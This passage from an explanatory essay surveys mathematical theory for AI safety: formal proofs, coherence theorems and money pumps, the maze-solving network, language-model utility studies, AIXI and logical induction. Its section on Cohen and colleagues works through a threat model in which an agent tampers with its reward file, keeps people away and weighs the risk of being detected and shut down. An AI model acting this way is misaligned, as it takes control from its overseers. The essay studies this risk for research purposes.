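Several people predicted today's abundance of proofs and thought it would greatly help safety. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a debate from 2024, one participant cited experts who correctly predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. The participant thought this would "open the floodgates" for applications in safety.

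*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay from the same year, gave a reason to expect it. A program can check a formal proof, so mathematics provides an unusually clean reward for reinforcement learning. The essay predicted a period in which AI could solve almost any problem a researcher posed but was still poor at long-term planning. It argued that alignment theorists should prepare by agreeing on formal definitions and writing lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each. It also recommended requiring formal proofs, because models tended to hide the flaws in arguments they couldn't complete.

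The essay predicted all this within two or three months, which was too soon. In a later comment, its author explained that no question lists existed because the language for asking the questions didn't exist either. The Lean community had not formalized probabilistic networks, computational complexity or Nash equilibria, and formalizing them had become too big a project for one undergraduate. Some of this has since changed. Levine points to a public collection of Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety, and to an automated system that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs that can read each other's code.

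In May 2026 another researcher argued at greater length that by early 2027 AI would be able to answer nearly any well-specified mathematical question, well before it could automate AI research. For a while, people's ability to verify systems would therefore improve faster than the systems themselves. Easily obtained proofs would matter most if alignment turned out to be hard, because that is when guarantees are worth having.

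People who build more capable systems can use a theorem prover as easily as people who try to make those systems safe, so the case for provers depends on safety gaining more. Proponents argued that it would, because developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, while a safety measure may have to work every time. They also argued that theory had contributed little to deep learning in twenty years, so making theory easier to produce shouldn't speed up deep learning much. One objection was that a full understanding of training could lead to better training methods too. Theory's limited success in helping people build networks is also some reason to doubt that it will help them much in understanding how networks behave.

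The case is more persuasive when it concerns definitions. A theorist who proposes a definition of power wants to know what it implies in a hundred small cases. An AI system can now work those out overnight, and the theorist can then revise the definition and try again. This would have helped with the power-seeking theorems. The street, the environments with cycles and the problem of a complete action log all concern what the definitions imply, and Turner and colleagues could have learned about them before choosing a title.

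However, the definitions don't describe gradient descent, so Turner could have derived all their consequences without discovering the objection about reward that changed his mind. Easily produced proofs let researchers compare a definition with its consequences faster, but they help with networks only if the theorem includes the training process.

In reply to the May 2026 case, other researchers said that theorem proving wasn't what held the field back. One knew of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a precise mathematical one is usually most of the work of solving it, and nobody has a reliable method for it. The researcher who made the case agreed that alignment needs conceptual insight more than further guarantees, but thought that some problems are closer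 to being formalized than others. Nobody is close to formalizing how an AI's values might converge on good ones, but formalizing how to break a network into circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations, seems much nearer.

A mathematician made the same concession in the Manifund proposal, which asked for money to write formal proofs. According to the proposal, theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks ways to settle conjectures, and nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* from ARIA, a British government research funder, describes tools to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work very quickly. One of its guiding questions is how to expand the range of systems that people can formally model.

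These replies suggest that precise assumptions are scarce, and that this shortage comes before the one in the numbered argument. An assumption has to be precise before anyone can test whether a network satisfies it. Optimal policies already have a precise definition, so the remaining work is to compare them with networks. Theorists still need definitions of "safe" and "has a goal".

### Two hundred pages of problems overnight

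If good problems are scarce, AI might supply those too. Levine tried this in July 2026 while preparing his survey of mathematics for AI safety. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while he slept. He then asked an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was really open, well posed, and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for a public collection.

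The audit also found a mistake in the existing literature. Andrew Critch had published a theorem about programs that cooperate if they can find a proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate. It relies on a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a classical result about when a formal system can prove a statement from the assumption that the statement is provable. While checking one of the new problems, Sol found a gap in Critch's proof of the bounded version and proposed a fix. Critch corrected the hypothesis of his theorem, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean. This is good evidence that AI can audit mathematics, because Critch could check for himself whether the gap was real.

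Some of the three tests in Levine's audit are easier to judge than others. A model can show that a problem isn't open by finding a solution in the literature, or by solving it. If it finds nothing, the problem may still have been solved under another name, and any problem's status can change quickly now that proofs are easy to produce. To test whether a problem is well-posed, a model can look for undefined terms, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions. Writing the problem in Lean would catch many of these faults, but it wouldn't show that the formal problem is the one Levine wanted people to solve.

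Relevance has no comparable check. The auditor can judge whether a sensible story connects a problem to safety, which is roughly what "plausible" means, but it can't compare that story with the results of applying the solution, because nobody has applied it. The two models also probably learned what counts as relevant from much the same literature. If that literature overstates the relevance of theorems about optimal policies, both models may do the same, and their agreement would be weak evidence of relevance.

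People who have worked on alignment theory disagree about relevance as well. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, where Levine announced the collection, one commenter thought that many of the field's problems were either ill-defined or too hard. The commenter's example was counterlogicals, statements about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists to study, so someone has to decide what properties a good account should have before there is anything to prove. The commenter wanted problems that mathematicians can make progress on and that stay connected to AI when formalized. An audit for well-posedness favors tractable problems but doesn't ensure that they stay connected to AI.

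One problem in Levine's survey reduces the CoinRun experiment to one dimension. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate a player who always reaches the coin. The coin is at the right-hand end except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of training episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network moves right when the coin is on the left, as a function of $\epsilon$, the network's size and how its input is encoded. For linear policies, the outcome is known to be determined by the input encoding, not the random starting weights. The problem is open for two-layer networks of finite size, even those with just two hidden neurons.

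This is a much better use of easily produced proofs than another theorem about optimal policies. It concerns a trained network, and its assumptions about the architecture, the loss and the data are true because the experimenter chooses them. A solution would predict what the network does where its training left two goals equally possible, which Krakovna and Kramar had to treat as a random draw. The woman would still have to study her language model to find out whether it generalizes like a tiny network in a corridor.

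## Whether a trained network acts as if it maximized one function

The woman can't look up her language model's goals, but she can study its choices to see whether they fit a single scale of value. The three views of the theorems first differ on this question. Anyone who expects the theorems to extend to trained agents needs networks to act, at least roughly, as if they maximized one function. Critics doubt that networks do. On the third view, someone has to measure whether they do, no matter how many theorems assume it.

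### Four conditions and a money pump

The usual reason for expecting capable systems to act this way is a coherence theorem, a result that connects conditions on an agent's preferences with the existence of a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
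- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then it prefers some gamble between L and N to M, and it prefers M to some other gamble between L and N.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it keeps that preference when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

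If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The function is built from the agent's choices. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the agent's preferences determine the rest of the function.

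The theorem doesn't show that any real system meets its conditions. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, begins by asking why an AI would care that a formalism is popular with academics. The best-known answer is that an agent that breaks the conditions can lose money and get nothing in return.

Suppose a software agent rents servers for a company. It prefers a contract in Dublin to one in Frankfurt, Frankfurt to Oslo, and Oslo to Dublin, and it will pay $10 to swap its contract for one it prefers. It starts with the Dublin contract and $100. A trader offers Oslo in exchange for Dublin, then Frankfurt for Oslo, then Dublin for Frankfurt. The agent accepts each time, and now has the Dublin contract and $70. After two more rounds it has $10. No utility function over the contracts could describe these preferences, because Dublin would need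 a higher utility than itself.

Alignment theorists, notably Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used such money pumps to make a prediction about AI. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out a version of the argument to test it. In this version, an agent that breaks any of the conditions will accept some series of trades certain to leave it worse off. Developers and competition will push AI systems toward competence, and an agent that anyone can drain of money isn't very competent. Highly capable systems will therefore meet the conditions and act as if they maximized expected utility. Levine says more cautiously that, over time, competition may select for agents that people can model well as maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way.

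### Gaps in the argument

Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands. One reason is that no known money pump works against an agent just because it violates continuity. For example, an agent that refuses to accept any chance of some terrible outcome would pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be unwise, but the penny buys something the agent wants, so the payment isn't a sure loss.

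Bales accepts that money pumps exist for the other three conditions. Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, argues that an agent can violate completeness and still avoid a sure loss. Suppose the server agent has no preference between Dublin and Oslo, even when one of them comes with an extra $10. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would take whichever contract came with the extra $10. The agent holds Dublin and $100. A trader offers to swap this for Oslo and $100, and then to swap that for Dublin and $90. The agent may accept both trades, which would leave it $10 poorer. It can avoid this loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. Dublin with $90 is worse than Dublin with $100, so the agent keeps Oslo.

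A defender of the argument can reply that such an agent still has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which contract the agent starts with, along with $100, and the trader then offers to swap both for the other contract and $110. If the agent always refuses, it gets an even chance of each contract, plus $100. If it always swaps, it gets the same even chance, plus $110. An agent that plans ahead will therefore swap, as if it valued the two contracts equally.

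Planning ahead can make incomplete preferences look complete, but it doesn't always. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that gave up Dublin and $100 to get Oslo must refuse Dublin and $90, while an agent that started with Oslo may accept it, so no single function of contracts and money fits both. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences, because an agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one wouldn't give anything up to change the timing.

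A function of whole histories does fit both agents, but the AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that some function of this kind fits any behavior, which is a more damaging objection. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule it actually follows, and 0 to all the others. Under that function, the agent that went around the loop and lost $90 was maximizing its utility. Unlike a constant reward function, this one makes the agent's actual behavior strictly better than any alternative. The claim that a system maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no behavior unless we limit what the function can depend on.

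Money-pump arguments need the same limit, because going around the loop is a loss only if the agent cares about contracts and money and not about how it got them. The natural reply is to consider only utility functions of that kind, or only simple ones. Bales thinks this could rescue the argument, but only if we start with some knowledge about the goals of AI systems. He suggests this knowledge could come from studying current training methods, or from a general tendency of successful agents to have simple goals. Either would be a finding about networks that doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. Consistency alone doesn't even make an agent more likely to seek resources. A trading system that refuses to lie, however profitable the lie, also has consistent preferences, some of which are about its own actions.

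Bales also doubts that competence requires immunity to money pumps. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each director's ranking is consistent, and companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. A money pump is only dangerous if someone knows about the flaw, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Fraud and superior information work just as well against an agent with consistent preferences, so developers might do better to guard against those instead. An AI that trains its own successor might also leave a preference cycle in place, because removing it would give the successor a preference that the AI doesn't share.

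Bales still expects some pressure toward approximate consistency, strongest in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This weaker claim is much more plausible than the original, and people can test it.

### Describing behavior and predicting it

None of these arguments requires a network to contain a utility function. In the exchange between Turner and Krakovna, another researcher compared utility to momentum, which bodies conserve without containing any record of it. Labeling a body with the wrong momentum does not change how it moves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise concluded only that a function describes the agent's preferences, not that the agent consults it.

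The comparison with momentum is good, but it sets a high standard. If a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 meters per second hits a 1-kilogram cart at rest and sticks to it, conservation of momentum implies that the pair will move at 2 meters per second. Momentum is useful because it correctly predicts collisions that nobody has watched yet. By the same standard, a utility function is a good description of a network if someone can estimate it from some of the network's choices and use it to predict others. Turner demanded the same when he objected to goals that people find only after seeing the behavior.

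A thermostat connected to a heater acts as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, but this description is accurate only while its surroundings stay the same. Levine imagines connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets even colder.

Prediction is harder because choices depend on beliefs as well as goals. In an example that Levine uses, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which of them can work. Experimenters set the probability $\alpha$ that the first is the right one and watch where the agent switches. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agent's estimates of how often each treatment cures a patient it suits, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the values it places on those cures. At the switching point,

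$$\alpha\,p_1u_1=(1-\alpha)\,p_2u_2.$$

If the agent switches at $\alpha=0.4$, then $p_1u_1$ is 1.5 times $p_2u_2$. The agent may believe that the first treatment is 1.5 times as effective, or it may value that cure 1.5 times as much, perhaps because the side effects are milder. The experimenters can tell which only if they already know its goal or its beliefs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalized this method by proving that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, anyone who knows an agent's utility function can use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of its environment. The result requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes. Levine points out that if the utility function is unknown, the same behavior fits many pairs of goals and beliefs.

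Researchers have tried to make the as-if description a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an earlier method in which Laurent Orseau and colleagues consider many possible utility functions and use Bayes's rule to work out how likely an observed system is to be an "agent" rather than "just a device". With this method, evidence can count against the as-if claim.

### The network that looked for cheese

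The most detailed test of these ideas on a trained network involves a simulated mouse. Researchers led by Lauro Langosco trained a network with 3.5 million weights to move the mouse through random mazes, starting at the bottom left. The network received a reward of 10 when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 mazes, the mouse reliably got the cheese.

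In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, then studied what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the old block and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In many of the others it went toward the corner, and in some it went to neither.

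The choice was partly predictable from the maze's layout. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model with three measurements of the maze was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't seen. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was near the top-right corner, when it was only a few steps from the fork, and when it was close to the fork in a straight line. Distance from the corner mattered most, and gave 77.3% accuracy by itself.

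Turner had recorded predictions before seeing any of this. He expected the mouse to head for the top-right block and to search for cheese more strongly once there, because training had reinforced those behaviors. He also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the number of steps. The team's first write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports some mistaken expectations. The team expected the mouse to go for the cheese more often when the fork was near the corner, but their first analysis found the opposite, which they later judged to be a statistical artifact. They also assumed at first that the mouse had only two goals, cheese and corner, and dismissed the mazes where it pursued neither as exceptions.

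A random training-compatible goal predicts behavior as poorly here as it did with the delivery robot's look-alike rooms. In training, the mouse never saw cheese outside the block, so Krakovna and Kramar's assumption doesn't constrain rewards in the new mazes. If a maze has 300 open squares with independent random rewards, the cheese square has a 1 in 300 chance of having the highest reward, but the mouse went there more than two-thirds of the time.

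That is strong evidence against the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly, but much weaker evidence for Turner's theory of how training shapes motivation. Several readers posted guesses before the team published its results, and most of them also expected the mouse to go up and to the right and turn aside for nearby cheese. Any theory in which networks treat similar situations similarly would do far better than one in 300.

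A less arbitrary utility function fits better. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 12 and each step of delay multiplies value by 0.95. If the corner is 15 steps away, it is worth about 5.6 to the mouse. Cheese 10 steps away is worth 6.0, so the mouse takes it, but cheese 14 steps away is worth only 4.9, so the mouse goes to the corner. This function describes a mouse that wants both things and usually takes what is near. It also makes distance matter only through the number of steps, so moving the cheese closer in a straight line without shortening the path should have no effect.

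There is only thin evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese had an effect, though Turner's team thought it did. Such an effect would rule out this simple function. In the team's follow-up analysis, leaving that distance out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it didn't lower accuracy at all. The team also described a more elaborate function that might work, in which the mouse gains value every turn from being near the corner and doesn't know that taking the cheese ends the game. They thought this function was worth testing properly but doubted it would pass.

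Mini and colleagues had better evidence from inside the network. About halfway through it, eleven of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly match the layout of the maze) follow the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the mouse to a place they had chosen. This worked best near the route to the top-right corner, and in some places it didn't work at all. So the network contains something like a goal that people can redirect, but they can redirect it to some squares more easily than others. A proof that permutes rewards freely requires the goal to be equally easy to redirect to every square.

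The network also has a second output, which estimates future reward and helps guide training. If the mouse were maximizing that estimate, its moves would always lead where the estimate was highest. Langosco's group had already found that a network's policy and its value estimates can diverge in new situations, and Turner cited this as a reason not to treat the estimates as the network's utility function. The researcher who compared utility to momentum replied that a mistaken estimate, like a wrong label on the moving body, doesn't matter as long as some other function describes the behavior. The reply is correct, but anyone who makes it still has to find that function.

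Critics also objected that the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. One predicted that as networks got better at finding the cheese, describing them as planners with a single aim would become both simpler and more accurate. Another expected newer learning algorithms to look more like pure reward maximizers, and offered a small bounty to anyone who would test one of them, DreamerV3, on the cheese task.

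### How consistent language models' preferences are

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required the models to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

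They then fitted a utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The probability that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted functions on comparisons not used in the fitting, which is the kind of prediction the as-if defense requires. Larger models' answers were easier to predict.

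Larger models were also more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of triples would form a cycle. As models grew, the utility they assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. The rankings for GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels and the wording, or put the questions after long stretches of software work.

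This is the best evidence here that networks come to resemble maximizers, and it fits Bales's weaker claim. It doesn't show that anything like a money pump produced the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models share training text. A model that had learned how people generally rate outcomes would rank them consistently without ever having lost anything through cyclic preferences.

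The woman also cares less about the preferences her model states than about what it will do with her company's email. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behavior by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is a clear tendency but leaves up to two in five answers unexplained by the function. In Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the rate was 36.6%. When they retrained that model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but it named its own top option less often, 30.0% of the time.

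Different ways of asking can give conflicting answers. The function fitted to GPT-4o's choices implies that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large numbers of comparisons reveal values that a direct question doesn't. One could equally conclude that no single function describes both kinds of answer. No one has yet shown which kind predicts what the model would do in a real decision.

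The test of completeness also doesn't distinguish indifference from the kind of gap in preferences that Thornley describes. When models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter in whichever order the options appeared, with GPT-4o favoring "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference. They average over both orders, which produces an even split, and the fitted functions then predict other answers much better. But a gap would produce the same even split. Adding $10 to one option could tell the two apart. A model that was indifferent between a kayak and a horse should now choose the kayak with $10. If a model instead gave the same letter in both orders, that would suggest a gap, and its preferences would be incomplete even if they rarely formed a cycle.

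Models' choices can also be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a delay of $n$ months divides value by $1+kn$ for some constant $k$. If $k=0.1$, the model would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, because it would value the larger sum at only about $938. If both payments were a year further off, it would value them at about $455 and $536, so it would choose to wait. A model that kept using this curve would therefore change its mind as the year passed, and a trader could charge it to swap the smaller payment for the larger one, then charge it again to swap back. An agent with a constant discount rate would never reverse its choice in this way. The power-seeking theorems assume a constant rate, but as models got larger, the hyperbolic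 curve fitted their answers better and the constant rate fitted them worse.

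## Whether results about unlimited computation bind limited systems

An agent could have perfectly consistent preferences and still lack the time to work out which action satisfies them best. Expected-utility theory ignores the time this takes. Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, and AIXI, the agent that Marcus Hutter built on it, are extreme cases of this idealization because they consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Some warnings about advanced AI come from reasoning about agents of this kind. Those warnings apply to real systems only to the extent that the results behind them still hold when computation is limited.

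### Predicting with every program

Ray Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol of a sequence when the source could be anything a computer can simulate. Imagine a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and let coin tosses supply the bits of its program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$:

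$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum counts each program once, ignoring any unused bits that follow it. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$. Each new symbol eliminates the programs that would have printed something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Suppose the sequence so far is a thousand 1s and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other prints a thousand 1s and then switches to 0s, and it is 20 bits long because it also has to store the number 1,000. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$, so the predicted probability of another 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

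The method learns quickly if the true program is short. Suppose a program of $K$ bits produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. Whenever the predictor gives less than half its probability to the next symbol, that symbol eliminates more than half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below the true program's weight of $2^{-K}$, so this happens fewer than $K$ times.

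A similar bound holds when the source is random, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors*. If $\mu$ gives the true probabilities and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_{\mu}\sum_a\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the errors must approach zero. But $K(\mu)$ depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is negligible over an infinite sequence but can be decisive over a short one. A translator of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes long, but it raises the bound by 693. Pure guessing on a predictable sequence of 0s and 1s adds an error of 1/2 per symbol, so the higher bound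 allows 1,386 more symbols of guessing. In the example with two programs, a language that gave the switching program 10 bits and the constant one 20 would put the probability of another 1 at 0.1%.

No program can compute $M$, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever without printing anything. Researchers can cap the programs' length and running time, but there are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

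### An agent outside its world

AIXI adds actions. At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. A hypothesis is now a program that computes percepts from actions, and the weighted mixture of all these programs is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture:

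$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big].$$

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs that can use the whole history of actions and percepts, so it needs neither the finite set of states nor the full observation that the power-seeking theorems assume. But it needs unlimited computation. Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. The environment receives actions and returns percepts, but nothing in it can alter the process that chooses the actions. AIXI can represent the possibility that an action leads to zero reward forever, but not the possibility that its own computation is running on a server someone is about to unplug, as the woman's language model is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is one attempt at a theory of agents that belong to the world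 they predict.

### Four bits

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of programming language can determine almost everything AIXI does. By contrast, in prediction that choice adds at most a constant to the bound on total error.

Their "dogmatic prior" starts from any computable policy, however bad. Suppose the policy is to always pull the left of two levers, and AIXI expects this to pay 0.3 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent pulls the left lever, and pays nothing ever again once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

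$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

If $\varepsilon=0.1$, AIXI gives $\nu$ ten times as much weight as $\xi$. Pulling the right lever is then worth at most $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, so AIXI pulls the left one. It would pull the left lever even if the right lever's true reward were 0.9. AIXI can't learn of the mistake from experience, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts for as long as it pulls the left lever.

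Any program in the old language needs at most four extra bits to run in the new one. Four bits would raise the error bound for pure prediction by at most 2.8, but they are enough to keep AIXI at the wrong lever indefinitely.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all, so making the agent computable doesn't remove the problem. The same problem affects the theory's standard measure of an agent's intelligence, which is its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of language gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

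These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some reference language only raises the question of which reference language to choose. Extra exploration would let the agent discover the right lever, but an agent that explores enough to guarantee good results in every computable environment also has to try actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. The problem also goes away if the agent looks further and further ahead and can always get back to any state, but an environment with a permanent off state doesn't meet the second condition.

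An agent with unlimited computation still depends on its starting assumptions. A claim about what any sufficiently intelligent agent would do therefore has to include assumptions about the agent's prior.

### Reaching for the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make such a claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards and plans in an environment it doesn't fully know.

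Suppose a woman rates an agent's work, a program writes her rating to a file, and the agent receives the number in the file as its reward. The agent's rewards could depend on her satisfaction or on the file. While the file records her ratings correctly, every observation fits both explanations. The agent can test them by writing a 1 to the file. If the reward goes up, the agent has a reason to take control of the file and keep people away from it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would eventually compete with people for resources such as energy, and that people would lose.

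The argument depends on several assumptions, and only some of them concern the network itself.

| Assumption | Could someone check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent infers a goal from its rewards and plans to achieve it | In part, by moving the source of reward and seeing whether the agent's choices follow |
| It generates hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do | Yes, with prediction tasks, though not for every hypothesis that matters |
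| It understands what an experiment costs and what it could learn | Yes, by offering it experiments with known costs |
| It has no strong bias toward the goal its designers intended | Only by letting the two explanations come apart, and the agent may recognize the test |
| Testing the explanations is cheap under either one | Mostly by examining permissions, logs and supervision |
| With enough possible actions, some way to intervene exists | Finding one way would confirm it, but a failed search proves little |
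| The agent can beat people who try to stop it | Only in limited contests |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* defends the last assumption by saying that beating an advanced AI would be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. But Go players have the same kinds of move, while a developer can decide which files an agent may open. The comparison fits an agent that already has wide access to the internet better.

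The assumption about cost deserves more attention than it might seem to need. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.5 per step, and writing to the file would earn 1 per step if the reward depends on the file. Suppose also that the explanation involving the file takes ten more bits to state, so the agent puts the odds against it at 1,024 to 1. If a failed test costs the agent one step's reward, the test is worthwhile when

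$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>1{,}024,$$

which means a discount rate above about 0.999. But suppose a failed test costs the agent all its later reward, because the woman notices and shuts it down. Then the test is worthwhile only if the explanation involving the file is more likely than not, however patient the agent is. Good monitoring could therefore defeat the argument's conclusion for an agent that meets all its other assumptions, as long as the agent believes the monitoring works.

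Turner's objection about reward also applies here, because a network trained with policy gradients needn't form any hypothesis about where its reward comes from. Cohen and colleagues have a good argument about agents that do form such hypotheses, but the woman would first have to find out whether hers does. They also discuss designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that look only a short way ahead or imitate people, and explain their concerns about each. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, had already analyzed when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward.

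### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory requires a kind of unlimited computation even when there is only one hypothesis. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it follows logically from $1+1=2$, and a consequence can't be less probable than the statement it follows from. A perfect Bayesian would then have to be as sure of $\varphi$ as of $1+1=2$ before doing any calculation.

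In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) tried to do without unlimited power of deduction. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in $\varphi$ pays $1 if $\varphi$ is true, and a probability of 10% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 10 cents. As trading goes on, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (reasonably efficiently) makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

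This condition has many consequences. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of $\pi$, a logical inductor's probability that the $n$th digit is a 7 approaches 10%. A logical inductor also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before anyone could prove each one. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the condition, so a logical inductor is computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. Levine suggests using one when an agent needs a degree of confidence about what another program will do but can't yet prove it.

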